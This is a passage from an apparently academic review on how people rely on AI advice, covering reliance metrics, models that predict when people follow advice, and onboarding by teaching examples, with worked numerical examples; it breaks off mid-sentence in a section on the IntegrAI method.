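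Rates with the same name can also have different denominators. The person in the earlier example, who follows the AI on 90% of type A cases and 60% of type B cases, ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 71% of all cases where the advice is wrong. Among only the cases where the advice is wrong and their first answer was right, they switch to the wrong answer 63% of the time. A formula that Raees and Papangelis list for over-reliance divides the number of these harmful switches by *all* initial disagreements, which gives 32%. Comparing over-reliance across papers therefore requires checking the formula each one uses.

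Guo and colleagues object more fundamentally that all of these labels depend on how the case turned out. A person can make the choice that is more likely to be right and still turn out to be wrong. In the 1,000-case example, the ideal policy has an RAIR of 66% and an RSR of 90%, so a person who follows it perfectly would still be labelled as over-relying in about 19 cases and under-relying in 60.

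Judging by outcomes can even make under-reliance look like over-reliance. If the AI is right on 85% of type B cases, the best policy is to always follow it. The same person, who follows it on 90% of type A cases and 60% of type B cases, then makes about 53 errors by following wrong advice and 46 by rejecting right advice. Over-reliance looks like the bigger problem by this count, yet the person follows the AI too little. Guo and colleagues point out this contradiction in published work, where people did worse than the AI alone and researchers still blamed over-reliance. Their definition avoids it by comparing the person's reliance level with that of the best policy, which has to be estimated.

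### Why stated trust is a poor substitute

Many researchers ask people how much they trust the AI, which is much easier than recording what they do. Raees and Papangelis argue that these ratings measure perceptions rather than reliance. A person may trust a system because it usually agrees with them, or follow a system they distrust because they have to. A single rating also can't show whether the person follows the advice in the right cases. Ratings may help explain why someone relies on an AI, but they can't replace a record of what the person did.

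### Questions with no right answer

RAIR, RSR and the two losses can be calculated only when each decision has a right answer or at least a score. Many people now ask language models whether to leave a job or whether a friend treated them badly, and these questions have no known right answers to score against. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) instead classify requests by what the person hands over to the AI. Their typology has four tasks, each with an "oracle" role that leaves the judgement to the AI and an alternative role that leaves it with the person.

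| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | *Interpreter*: say whether a text message means the sender is upset | *Contextualizer*: list several ways to read the message |
| Making a value judgement | *Evaluator*: say whether a boundary is unreasonable | *Deliberator*: set out how different people might see it |
| Choosing what to do | *Decision-maker*: plan my evening | *Strategist*: give me some options for the evening |
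| Writing something personal | *Ghost-writer*: write a message saying I can't come | *Editor*: make my draft warmer |

Five of the researchers built the typology by generalising nine roles from earlier work on relationship advice to other subjects. They sorted random batches of 100 real messages until no new roles appeared. They counted only explicit requests, so a message such as "I am feeling sad" gets no role, even if the writer hopes for advice. Factual questions and requests for fiction also get no role. These exclusions should keep the count of oracle requests on the low side.

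A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labels each message with one of the eight roles or "not applicable". To check these labels, two expert annotators independently labelled 219 messages, with up to 30 from each category. Cheng and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was above 0.65 between the model and each annotator and 0.67 between the two annotators, so the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. One annotator also checked 100 messages that the model had labelled "not applicable" and agreed with 98. The labels are good enough for comparing thousands of messages, but any single label could easily be wrong, especially if the message contains several requests.

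Cheng and colleagues used the typology to track oracle requests over time and to test whether people know how they use AI. Fifty-two people ranked their own uses, then donated the labels from their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent role. Across the group, *Decision-maker* ranked fourth in the self-reports but first in the histories. *Deliberator* ranked second in the self-reports but second to last in the histories. This gap is another reason to prefer records of behaviour to self-reports, though labelling errors may account for some of it.

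The typology classifies how people ask for advice, but an oracle request isn't yet reliance in the sense of acting on advice, since somebody can ask an AI whether to resign, read its reply and ignore it. Cheng and colleagues also don't say which questions people ought to answer themselves. In a separate experiment, they asked people which way they were leaning on a personal decision before and after a conversation. Like a switching rate, this measure can be used without knowing the right answer, but it can't show whether a change of mind was a good one.

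## Predicting when a person will follow the advice

RAIR, RSR and the two losses describe reliance that has already happened. Someone designing an advisor also needs to predict what a person will do with advice they haven't seen yet, including which wrong answers they will catch. This requires a model of the person's reliance policy.

Let a = 1 if the person acts on the advice and a = 0 if they keep their own answer. Let c_H be the person's confidence in their own answer, and c_AI the confidence the AI displays. In the examples below, the person and the AI disagree unless otherwise noted.

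### A threshold on the person's own confidence

In the simplest model, people follow the AI when they are unsure of themselves:

$$a=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_H<\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model needs little data because it has only one number to estimate, the threshold τ. It uses the person's confidence before the advice and their final decision. If someone follows the AI at 55%, 60% and 65% confidence and keeps their own answer at 80%, 85% and 95%, any τ between 65% and 80% predicts all six decisions correctly. Real decisions are less cleanly separated, so the best τ is the one that gives the fewest wrong predictions. Mozannar and colleagues' guess about untrained people is one version of this rule, with τ at 77.5% in the 1,000-case example.

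The rule uses only the person's confidence, so it makes the same prediction whether the AI displays 55% or 99% confidence. It also predicts that someone who is 77% confident will certainly follow the advice and someone who is 78% confident will certainly refuse it. In *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) criticise similarly simple assumptions in earlier research, such as the assumption that people always accept advice when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. Their own models all include the AI's confidence, so their experiment doesn't test a threshold on the person's confidence alone. The rule is most useful as a baseline that a more complicated model should beat.

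### A probability that depends on both confidences

A second kind of model gives a probability of following the advice instead of a yes or no. Here is an invented example:

$$P(a=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(c_{AI}-c_H)}}$$

If the AI is 90% confident and the person is 60% confident in a different answer, the person follows the advice with probability 77%. The probability is 23% if those confidence levels are swapped and 50% if they are equal. The number 4 sets how sharply people respond to the difference in confidence, and a very large number would turn the curve into a threshold. A fitted model would normally have a constant and separate coefficients for the AI's confidence and the person's, because people may respond more to one than to the other.

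Wang and colleagues derive the probability from a theory of choice. In their setting, a right final decision earns one point and a wrong one loses β points. If p is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI's answer is right, the expected scores are

$$u_{\text{accept}}=(1+\beta)\,w(p)-\beta,\qquad u_{\text{reject}}=1-(1+\beta)\,w(p)$$

The function w comes from prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities:

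$$w(p)=\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With k = 0.63, for example, people treat a 90% chance as if it were 80%. A selection rule then turns the two scores into a probability. Wolczynski and colleagues use the basic logit rule, which simplifies to

$$P(a=1)=\frac{e^{\delta u_{\text{accept}}}}{e^{\delta u_{\text{accept}}}+e^{\delta u_{\text{reject}}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta(1+\beta)(2w(p)-1)}}$$

If δ is zero, people choose at random. If it is very large, they always choose the option with the higher score.

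This leaves the question of how people arrive at p. Wang and colleagues compare several ways of combining the AI's confidence with the person's own. Somebody who is 60% confident in the opposite answer gives the AI's answer a 40% chance, so the rules produce these values of p:

| Rule | AI 90%, person 60% for the other answer | AI 60%, person 90% for the other answer | Both 60% for the same answer |
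|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two chances | 65% | 35% | 60% |
| Average their log-odds | 71% | 29% | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | 86% | 14% | 69% |
| Adjusted naive Bayes (γ = 0.95) | 85% | 15% | 68% |

Naive Bayes multiplies the odds from the two judgements, as if they were independent evidence. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists make much the same mistake. Before multiplying, the adjusted version moves each probability towards 50%, and γ controls how far.

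Wang and colleagues tested the models on people assessing the risk of loans with an AI's help. Models that included the person's own judgement explained the decisions better than models that used only the AI's confidence. Wolczynski and colleagues report that adjusted naive Bayes, with probabilities distorted by w, generally fitted best in that experiment. This ranking helps a designer choose a model, but doesn't show how accurately the model would predict a new person's decisions.

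The experiment also varied the penalty, β. In the formula, accepting the advice scores higher whenever w(p) is above 50%, whatever the penalty. Yet when the stakes were higher, people trusted the AI less and relied more on their own judgement. A model fitted to low-stakes practice could therefore overestimate how much people will rely on the AI in real use.

Wolczynski and colleagues built simulated experts from these formulas. With their settings (δ = 5, β = 0.5, k = 0.63 and γ = 0.95), these experts follow the advice in 98% of cases like the one in the first column and 2% of cases like the one in the second. The invented curve gave 77% and 23% for the same cases. Wolczynski and colleagues chose most of these settings by judgement, so their simulations can't show how well the model predicts real experts.

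### A trust state that changes with experience

A model based only on confidence makes the same prediction on somebody's first day with an AI as on their hundredth. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, let recent successes and failures change the prediction. They use a hidden Markov model, in which the person is always in one of a few trust states that nobody can observe directly. It has three parts:

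$$P(z_1=k\mid x_1,o)$$

$$P(z_t=k'\mid z_{t-1}=k,\;x_t,\;e_{t-1})$$

$$P(a_t=1\mid z_t=k,\;x_t,\;e_{t-1})$$

The first gives the chance of each starting state, based on the person's background o (such as age, education and familiarity with AI) and the first task x_1. The second gives the chance of moving between states, and the third gives the chance of accepting the advice. Here x_t includes the features of the task and the penalty for a mistake, and e_{t−1} records whether the previous advice was right and whether the person accepted it.

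In an invented example with two states, trusting people accept 90% of advice and wary people accept 30%. If a new user has an 80% chance of being trusting, the predicted chance of acceptance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. If the user accepts, the chance that they are trusting rises to 92% (0.72/0.78), because trusting people accept more often. Suppose the advice then turns out to be wrong, and this makes 40% of trusting people wary and 10% of wary people trusting. The user now has a 56% chance of being trusting, and the predicted chance of acceptance on the next task falls to 64%. If the advice was right instead, and this keeps 95% of trusting people trusting and makes 30% of wary people trusting, the next prediction is 84%.

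Li and colleagues fitted their model to 245 online workers, who judged from short profiles whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant did 20 tasks with an AI that was right on 15 of them, and learned after each task whether their own decision was right. Participants gained 10 points for each right decision and lost either 5 or 20 for each wrong one, depending on their group. The model fitted best with three trust states, and this version predicted the overall pattern of acceptance and individual decisions better than the alternatives, which included logistic regression, a recurrent neural network and a cost-benefit model adapted from Wang and colleagues. Trust was more stable in the group with the higher penalty.

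This is the best predictive evidence for any of the four kinds of model, but participants saw the AI's answer without its confidence, so the adapted cost-benefit model had to estimate the AI's reliability from its recent record. The result doesn't show that trust states predict better when a product does display confidence. Participants also gave only a final answer, so "acceptance" here measures how often their answer matched the AI's, not how often they changed their answer to match it.

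"Trust" usually means a subjective belief, as in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). Li and colleagues, however, inferred "trust states" from people's behaviour, so these states may reflect anything that makes people more or less likely to accept advice, including boredom.

The model also needs quick feedback, which many jobs, such as breast screening, don't provide. Even with quick feedback, e_{t−1} records that the advice failed but not what kind of case it failed on, so the model can't directly represent someone who learns that the AI is bad at type B cases. A nearest-neighbour model, in which the person recalls similar past cases, can represent this.

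### Checking only when it is cheap enough

The confidence models assume that the person has an answer to compare with the advice. Often they don't. Somebody who asks an AI what a long contract says about cancellation would have to read the contract to find out whether the reply is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the cost of checking against its benefit. In a minimal version of this idea, the person checks the advice if

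$$r\,(1-q)\,L>C$$

Here q is the probability the person assigns to the advice being right, and L is what they lose by acting on wrong advice. C is what they give up to check the advice, and r is the probability that a check exposes wrong advice. People who don't check follow the advice. Two simplifying assumptions are that someone who finds an error also finds the right answer, and that a check never leads anyone to reject right advice.

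Suppose acting on wrong advice costs $10, the person knows the AI is right 90% of the time, and a check catches 80% of errors. A check then saves 80 cents on average. If checking takes a dollar's worth of the person's time, they never check, and 10% of decisions are wrong. If a clearer display cuts that to 50 cents, they always check, and only 2% are wrong.

Now suppose the AI improves to 95%. A check is worth only 40 cents, so the person stops checking, and the share of wrong decisions rises from 2% to 5%. This is sensible for the person, whose average cost per case falls from 70 cents to 50. But a patient or an employer who bears the cost of the errors would prefer the less accurate AI whose advice the person checked.

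*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites Vasconcelos and colleagues among several studies that linked over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. Both findings fit the cost-benefit account, because checking takes more effort when the task is hard or the explanation is long. They support the predicted direction, but that is weaker evidence than correctly predicting which advice a new person will check. To test that, a researcher would need to vary how much effort checking takes and record whether people opened the evidence and how long they spent on it.

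### Estimating a model

Estimating a confidence model starts with an unaided round, in which people answer a set of past cases and state their confidence. In a second round they see the AI's answer and confidence and make a final decision. Wolczynski and colleagues recommend collecting this data where mistakes do no harm, before building the final advisor. Only disagreements are useful here, and they make up about 36% of the 1,000-case example, so collecting 100 of them takes about 280 cases. If p_i is the model's predicted chance that the person follows the advice in disagreement i, the designer picks the parameters that maximise

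$$\sum_i\big[a_i\log p_i+(1-a_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

A good fit doesn't prove that displayed confidence changes behaviour. Suppose doctors follow advice shown with 95% confidence more often than advice shown with 65%. The number may have persuaded them, or the AI may be more confident on clear cases, where a doctor who takes a second look often notices what they missed. To separate these explanations, the designer can show the AI's confidence to a random half of the doctors on each case. Changing the number at random gives more information, but it means showing people false confidence levels, so it is safer on practice cases, with an explanation afterwards. The designer can also randomise which advice people see, including some that is wrong. Nobody can randomly assign a person's own confidence, so its coefficient may still reflect other differences between cases.

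The designer should then test the model on new people by holding out all of each test person's decisions. If the designer splits the data by decision instead, each person's habits appear in both the training set and the test set, and the test overstates how well the model predicts new people. Accuracy also needs a baseline, because if people follow 80% of advice, a model that always predicts "follow" is 80% accurate. Checking the model's probabilities is more informative, for example by seeing whether people follow about 77% of the advice that the model gives a 77% chance of being followed. For a trust-state model, the designer should also test how well it predicts a new person's later decisions from their first few.

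### How the predictions go wrong

Confidence models use a person's stated confidence, which may be a poor guide to their accuracy. Wolczynski and colleagues simulated a heart specialist who diagnoses men correctly 90% of the time and women only 60% of the time, but is 97.5% confident about both. If the AI disagrees with 90% confidence, the invented logistic curve gives a 43% chance that the specialist follows its advice, for men and women alike. A designer who used the specialist's real accuracy instead of stated confidence would predict 50% for men and 77% for women. The 43% prediction is right if the specialist behaves according to the curve, but it means the specialist will reject most of this advice about women, whose diagnoses are where they most need help.

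Pooling data from different people can hide the fact that they respond in opposite ways. Suppose half of users follow a confident AI 77% of the time and an unconfident one 23% of the time, while the other half distrust a confident AI and do the reverse. The pooled rate is 50% in both conditions, so displayed confidence seems to have no effect, although it strongly affects every user.

Pooling users' data can also make trust appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose half of users always have a 90% chance of following the advice and the other half always have a 10% chance. In the pooled data, people who followed the last piece of advice follow the next one 82% of the time, and people who rejected the last one follow the next one 18% of the time. Trust seems to grow when people follow advice and shrink when they reject it, even though each person's chance of following it stays the same. A better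 sign of real change is that people who accepted a piece of advice are less likely to accept the next one after learning that the first was wrong than after learning that it was right.

Real users seem to differ. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) modelled how AI help changes the weight people give to different information, and found that people with different cognitive styles responded differently. A model can account for such differences by giving each person their own parameters and assuming that these come from a shared distribution. It then starts with typical values for a new user and gradually adjusts them as that user makes decisions.

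People's reliance can also change when the advisor changes. People who have learned that an AI's "90%" is reliable may keep following it for a while after an update makes it overconfident, then stop. Their reliance could also change when a designer uses a reliance model to alter the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues fit their reliance model to people's responses to a general-purpose AI, then use it to build a different, personalised one. This works in their simulations, but each simulated expert applies the same rule to any advisor, so the simulations can't show whether a new advisor would change that rule. When they added noise to the reliance model to test imperfect estimates, the advisor's benefit fell as the errors grew.

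*Decoding AI's Nudge* notes that black-box models adapt easily to different kinds of AI help but make it hard to see why people decide as they do. A designer who doesn't know why people followed the old advisor has little basis for predicting whether they will follow the new one. An interpretable model gives the designer specific assumptions to check, but both kinds of model need new data after a substantial update to the advisor.

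### What drives reliance on language models

Most of this modelling research used simple AI systems that gave yes/no recommendations. Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and the questions they are asked often have no right answer. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer an AI advisor that matches their decision, their reasons or both.

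They first gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values. The participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation. Each dilemma set two values against each other, in this case caring for others and achievement. Park and colleagues treated the option linked to a participant's higher-scoring value as the decision that the participant's values favoured. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma, and participants chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision:

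| Advisor | Reply to someone who puts caring above achievement | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reasons | Go to the party, because being there shows you care | 31% |
| Matches decision only | Go to the party, because it strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Matches reasons only | Stay home, because caring also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative view when it appeals to their own values. The results could also have a simpler explanation. Some people may have wanted the decision that their values didn't favour, and only one of the three advisors recommended it. The questionnaire measured general values, and a person who ranks caring above achievement may still want to stay home and prepare. The other two advisors recommended the decision that the person's values favoured, and together they received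 60% of the choices. Between those two, matching reasons made no detectable difference. A fourth advisor, with the opposite decision and the opposite reasons, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The participants then considered using the same advisors for new tasks, and this time they could decline every advisor. Across one set of six situations, they did so in 12% of cases when they would only consult the advisor and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. In a different set of situations, where the advisor would draft a message for them to review, they declined in 27% of cases. The third of participants with the strongest value priorities refused a consultation 17% of the time, compared with 5% for the third with the weakest.

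Compared with the first part, choices also shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the advisor that matched only reasons to the one that matched both. The advisor's role may not have caused this shift, because participants no longer saw what each advisor would say before choosing. Throughout, the study measured which advisor people would choose, not whether they would follow its advice. Still, it suggests that a model of reliance on chatbots should include the advisor's role and the strength of the person's values, which the confidence models omit.

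The cost of checking probably matters with chatbots too. Figliè and colleagues randomly assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to get factory data from either a language-model assistant or a dashboard. The assistant made the work feel less demanding and sped up the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool was consistently more accurate. When asked about later decisions, participants didn't favour relying on the assistant alone, and their self-rated skill with data didn't reliably change the effects of either tool. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the assistant with a visual overview and evidence that users can verify, which would lower C in the cost-benefit model.

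## Teaching with selected examples

A model of someone's reliance policy can also help improve that policy. Onboarding teaches people when to follow a particular AI before they start using it. One way is to show them a few past cases and let them generalise. A new user may have time for only ten or so cases, and a 2021 method by Mozannar and colleagues chooses them by simulating what the person would learn from each.

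### A learner who remembers cases

The simulated learner starts with a prior rule, g_0, for when to use the AI. From each teaching case z_i, the learner remembers the better choice, r_i (1 for using the AI's answer, 0 for not), and a radius, γ_i, which sets how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. The lessons that apply to a new case Z are

$$B(Z)=\{\,i : K(Z,z_i)>\gamma_i\,\}$$

K measures similarity, so a higher γ_i means a smaller region. The learner uses these lessons if there are any, and otherwise falls back on the prior rule:

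$$r(Z,A)=\begin{cases}\text{vote}(B(Z)) & \text{if } B(Z)\neq\emptyset\\ g_0(Z,A) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If several lessons apply, they vote, and the more similar cases count for more:

$$\text{vote}(B(Z))=\arg\max_{k\in\{0,1\}}\sum_{i\in B(Z)}\mathbb{1}\{r_i=k\}\,K(Z,z_i)$$

Mozannar and colleagues took the idea from research in cognitive science, which suggests that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences.

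The effect of a teaching case depends on both the lesson and its radius, meaning how widely the person applies it. In the 1,000-case example, suppose the person starts out ignoring the AI, which gives 77.5% accuracy. Showing them one type A case with the lesson "use the AI" raises this to 87.5% if they apply the lesson to all of type A and nothing else. Accuracy rises to only 82.5% if they apply it to just half of type A, or to all of type A and half of type B.

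### Choosing the cases

The data that a developer collects to estimate ideal routing also give the better choice for each past case. Let L(D) be the total loss on these cases for a learner who has studied the teaching set D. A greedy algorithm starts with no teaching cases and repeatedly adds the case and radius that cut the loss most:

$$(z,\gamma)=\arg\min_{z_i,\,\gamma}\;L\big(D_t\cup\{(z_i,\gamma)\}\big)$$

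It considers only regions in which at least a share α of the cases have the same better choice as z_i. Setting α = 1 requires every case in a region to have the same better choice, and setting α = 0 removes the restriction.

For consistent regions, Mozannar and colleagues prove that m greedily chosen cases do nearly as well as the best possible set of m cases, D*:

$$L(D_m)\le\Big(1-\frac{1}{e}\Big)L(D^*)+\frac{1}{e}\,L(\emptyset)$$

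L(∅) is the loss under the prior rule alone. If the prior rule leads to 200 errors and the best nine cases would cut that to 100, nine cases chosen greedily would leave at most 137.

The proof relies on diminishing returns. Suppose one teaching case would correct 60 of the learner's choices and another would correct 50, with 20 in common. After the first, the second corrects only 30. A teaching case is never worth more later than it was earlier. Now compare the greedy set, at any step, with the best set of m cases. Adding all m of those cases would close the whole remaining gap, and their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes 1/m of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After m steps, the remaining share of the gap is therefore at most

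$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)^m\le\frac{1}{e}\approx 37\%$$

This argument holds only if all the cases in a region call for the same choice. Otherwise, a new lesson can undo choices that the learner already had right, and other lessons can raise or lower its value. The guarantee also assumes that the learner adopts exactly the intended radius, and it covers only the cases that the algorithm selected from. It therefore shows that the algorithm picks good cases for this imaginary learner, but an experiment is needed to show whether real people learn the same way.

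### The lesson

For each teaching case, the person goes through four steps:

1. They work on the case as they would in real use, and either answer it or hand it to the AI.
2. They see the right answer, the AI's answer and which choice would have been better.
3. They see two contrasting cases, one just inside the region and one just outside, which call for opposite choices. They also see some words that are typical of the region.
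4. They write a rule in their own words, saying what kind of case this is and whether to use the AI for it.

The contrasting cases are there to help people judge how far the lesson extends.

### The experiment with crowd workers

Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia, and randomly assigned 50 to each of three groups. The first group received the full lesson on nine teaching cases. The second received a lesson based on LIME, a method that highlights the words that most influenced a model's answer. These workers solved nine cases and viewed another nine, with highlights but no contrasting cases. The third group received no teaching.

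Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback, and could press a button to let the AI answer. The two taught groups couldn't see the AI's answer before pressing the button, but they could reread their own rules. The untaught group could see the AI's answer, which gave that group an advantage.

The AI was simulated. It covered 11 topics, such as plants, films and football, and was always right on some and always wrong on the others. Mozannar and colleagues had first examined a real question-answering model, but found only a few small regions where it did badly. A real model's errors may therefore be much harder to teach than the simulated ones.

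The scores below are F1 scores, which give partial credit to answers that share words with the right one.

| | Full lesson | LIME lesson | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions the worker answered | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions the worker gave to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share given to the AI | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |

Workers who got the full lesson and workers who got no teaching had almost the same overall score. But only the untaught workers could see the AI's answer, so the lesson may have made up for not seeing it. Measuring what teaching added would require an untaught group that couldn't see the answer either.

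The full lesson seems to have helped people recognise when to answer for themselves, but not when to use the AI. The AI was right on seven of each worker's 15 questions, so pressing the button at random would give a score of about 47 on the questions handed over. Workers with the full lesson scored 50.7, which is within the margin of error of chance. The untaught workers scored 57.8, but that isn't a fair comparison because, as Mozannar and colleagues suggest, they could answer a question themselves, see that the AI agreed and press the button to save effort. The LIME group couldn't do that. Workers with the full lesson scored barely higher than the LIME group on the questions they handed over, but almost 11 points higher on the questions they answered themselves. This pattern could arise if workers gave the AI whatever they found difficult, without knowing anything about its strengths.

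Of the 50 workers with the full lesson, 25 wrote accurate rules, such as that the AI is bad at questions about plants, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. The others wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or unrelated to the topic. The two lessons differed in both their cases and their presentation, so the experiment can't show whether the algorithm's selection or the contrasting cases made the difference.

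Among workers with the full lesson, those who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 overall and the rest scored 53.5. This difference may not be due to learning the rules, because workers weren't randomly assigned to write accurate ones. Careful readers are more likely to work out the pattern and to answer questions about a passage correctly, so they would have scored higher even if the lesson hadn't helped anyone. Even the workers with accurate rules scored only 53.4 on the questions they gave to the AI, so many of them didn't follow their own rules, which were on the screen.

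### What the developer needs to know about the person

In simulations, Mozannar and colleagues tested what happens when the algorithm's assumptions about the learner are wrong. The simulated person was more accurate than the AI but used it too often. After 30 teaching cases, the learner's accuracy fell short of ideal routing by these amounts:

| What went wrong | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
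| Nothing | 6.4 |
| The developer didn't know the prior rule | 6.9 |
| The learner misjudged the radius | 9.7 |
| The developer didn't know the person's error pattern | 13.5 |
| No teaching at all | 16.7 |

It did little harm if the developer didn't know the person's prior rule, since that only wastes some lessons on things the person already does. But teaching lost most of its benefit when the developer didn't know where the person makes mistakes, because the developer then can't tell which choice is better and may teach the wrong one. The developer's estimate of the person's error rate on each kind of case could still be off by up to 25 percentage points with no noticeable loss.

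In the experiment with crowd workers, the algorithm had no information about the prior rule or the workers' errors. This mattered little, because using an AI that is always right can't lower a worker's score, and using one that is always wrong can't raise it. With a real AI that is right 80% of the time on some topic, the better choice depends on the person, so the experiment did not test the hardest part of the method on people.

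The developer also needs to know which cases the person sees as similar. Mozannar and colleagues approximated this with a similarity measure computed by software. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected data on how seeing a language model answer one question changes people's beliefs about how it will do on another. It found these generalisations predictable, so a developer could measure them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people expected them to succeed on questions they got wrong.

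### Tutorials on the task itself

An earlier experiment by Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, gives some reason to doubt that choosing examples carefully matters much. They randomly assigned 480 online workers to one of five tutorials or none, then asked them to spot fake hotel reviews without help. In the tutorials based on examples, people judged 10 reviews and, after each one, saw the right answer, the model's answer and highlighted words. Accuracy was about 60% after every tutorial, compared with 86% for the model. Only written guidelines and randomly chosen examples did significantly better than no training, and examples chosen by an algorithm did no better than random ones. In the group that had both guidelines and selected examples, 90% called the tutorial useful, although it worked no better than the others.

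All of the examples happened to be reviews that the model had classified correctly, so they could teach people to spot fake reviews but not to recognize when the model is wrong. In the formal model, Lai and colleagues were trying to improve h, the person's own answer, rather than r, the reliance policy, so the result on random examples may not apply to lessons about reliance. But selection made only a modest difference in one of Mozannar and colleagues' own simulations, where the learner absorbed every lesson perfectly. Accuracy on a task of classifying small photos was 96.4% with eight selected cases and 95.3% with eight random ones.

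### Practice with feedback

A simpler kind of onboarding lets people practise with the AI and tells them the right answer each time. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In one experiment, 420 students first answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then got advice on five of them from GPT-4.5, a 2025 model. About half the students discussed each question with the model, and the others saw a one-line hint. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that it was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that the student was very confident about.

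Among students who had conversations, these shares switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question:

| | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students didn't learn them | 38% | 48% |

Feedback clearly taught students about the model's record. Without it, the record made no detectable difference, so practice alone isn't enough. But feedback on a good record also made students more willing to give up a right answer. In Guo and colleagues' terms, they changed how much they relied on the model but didn't improve their discrimination. They had little chance to improve it, because the model's first four answers were either all right or all wrong, so students couldn't tell whether it was weaker in some subjects. Practice meant to teach discrimination needs both successes and failures, arranged so that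 people can see how they differ. The model's advice was also meant to persuade, so the figures might be lower for ordinary advice.

The form of the feedback matters too. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes three experiments, published by Gajos and Mamykina in 2022, in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People who made a decision and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who only heard whether they were right. People did learn when they gave their own answer and then saw a correct explanation. The experiments measured what people learned about food rather than about the AI.

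### Whether the lessons transfer and last

Onboarding is worth the time only if people still apply the lessons to new cases weeks later. *Verification Learning Theory* points out that psychologists have found people seldom notice, without a prompt, that a rule they know applies to a new case. The crowd workers who ignored their own rules may not have noticed that the rules applied.

People can also apply a lesson too widely. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people about the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo, using descriptions written by software instead of selected cases. Before and after the teaching, participants said whether they would use the model for each of 20 exam questions. Eighteen got better overall at anticipating its errors, but the group's accuracy at this fell from 64% to 12% on questions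 about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people matched these questions to descriptions that didn't fit. The overall gain is weak evidence that the teaching carries over to new questions, because participants saw the same 20 questions again straight away and there was no untaught group.

There is even less evidence on whether the lessons last. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session, so they can't show whether lessons last. Studies of related skills give mixed results. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), 342 people returned five months after being trained to spot AI-generated faces. Their accuracy was generally close to its level just after training, with average changes between −7.3 and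 +6.4 percentage points depending on the condition. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reported that conversations with an AI built no lasting skill at recognising false news over four weeks, though the study had no comparison group without AI. The effects of direct training may last longer than those of help with individual judgements, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish that. Lessons about an AI advisor can also go out of date when the AI changes.

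*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a better test for a related skill, checking claims without AI. People would judge new claims unaided 7 to 14 days after practice. If the aim is long-term use, they would be tested again later, because a one-week test can't show whether effects last for months. A delayed test of onboarding would have to keep the AI advisor available, because the skill being taught is knowing when to follow its advice. It would also need new cases from inside and outside the taught regions, and an untaught group that sees the same advice.

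## Teaching with rules learned from data

In the 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, people had to write their own rules about when to use the AI, and half of them got the rules wrong. IntegrAI, which Mozannar and colleagues built in 2023, writes the rules for them. It searches past cases for groups in which people's habits hurt their results the most, describes each group in a sentence, and teaches new users that description along with advice to use or ignore the AI.

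### Finding the regions

The developer first has people answer some cases alone. They then answer more cases with the AI's advice on screen but no training, and a "Use AI" button records when they rely on it. The second round shows which habits need changing.

The next step turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases get similar numbers. For images, IntegrAI uses CLIP, a model that puts pictures and sentences in the same space, so a photo of a snowy street is near the words "snowy street". A group of nearby images should therefore be easier to describe in words.

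A region is a neighbourhood in this space. Case i belongs to it if

$$\lVert w\circ\big((e_i,a_i)-c\big)\rVert<\gamma$$

Here e_i is the embedding, a_i is the AI's advice, c is the centre of the region and γ is its radius. The weights w stretch or shrink each dimension. Because the definition includes the advice, a region can be, for example, "night-time streets where the AI reports no traffic light".

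Each region N comes with one recommendation, either to use the AI or to ignore it. Its gain is the loss that people would avoid by following the recommendation instead of their habit:

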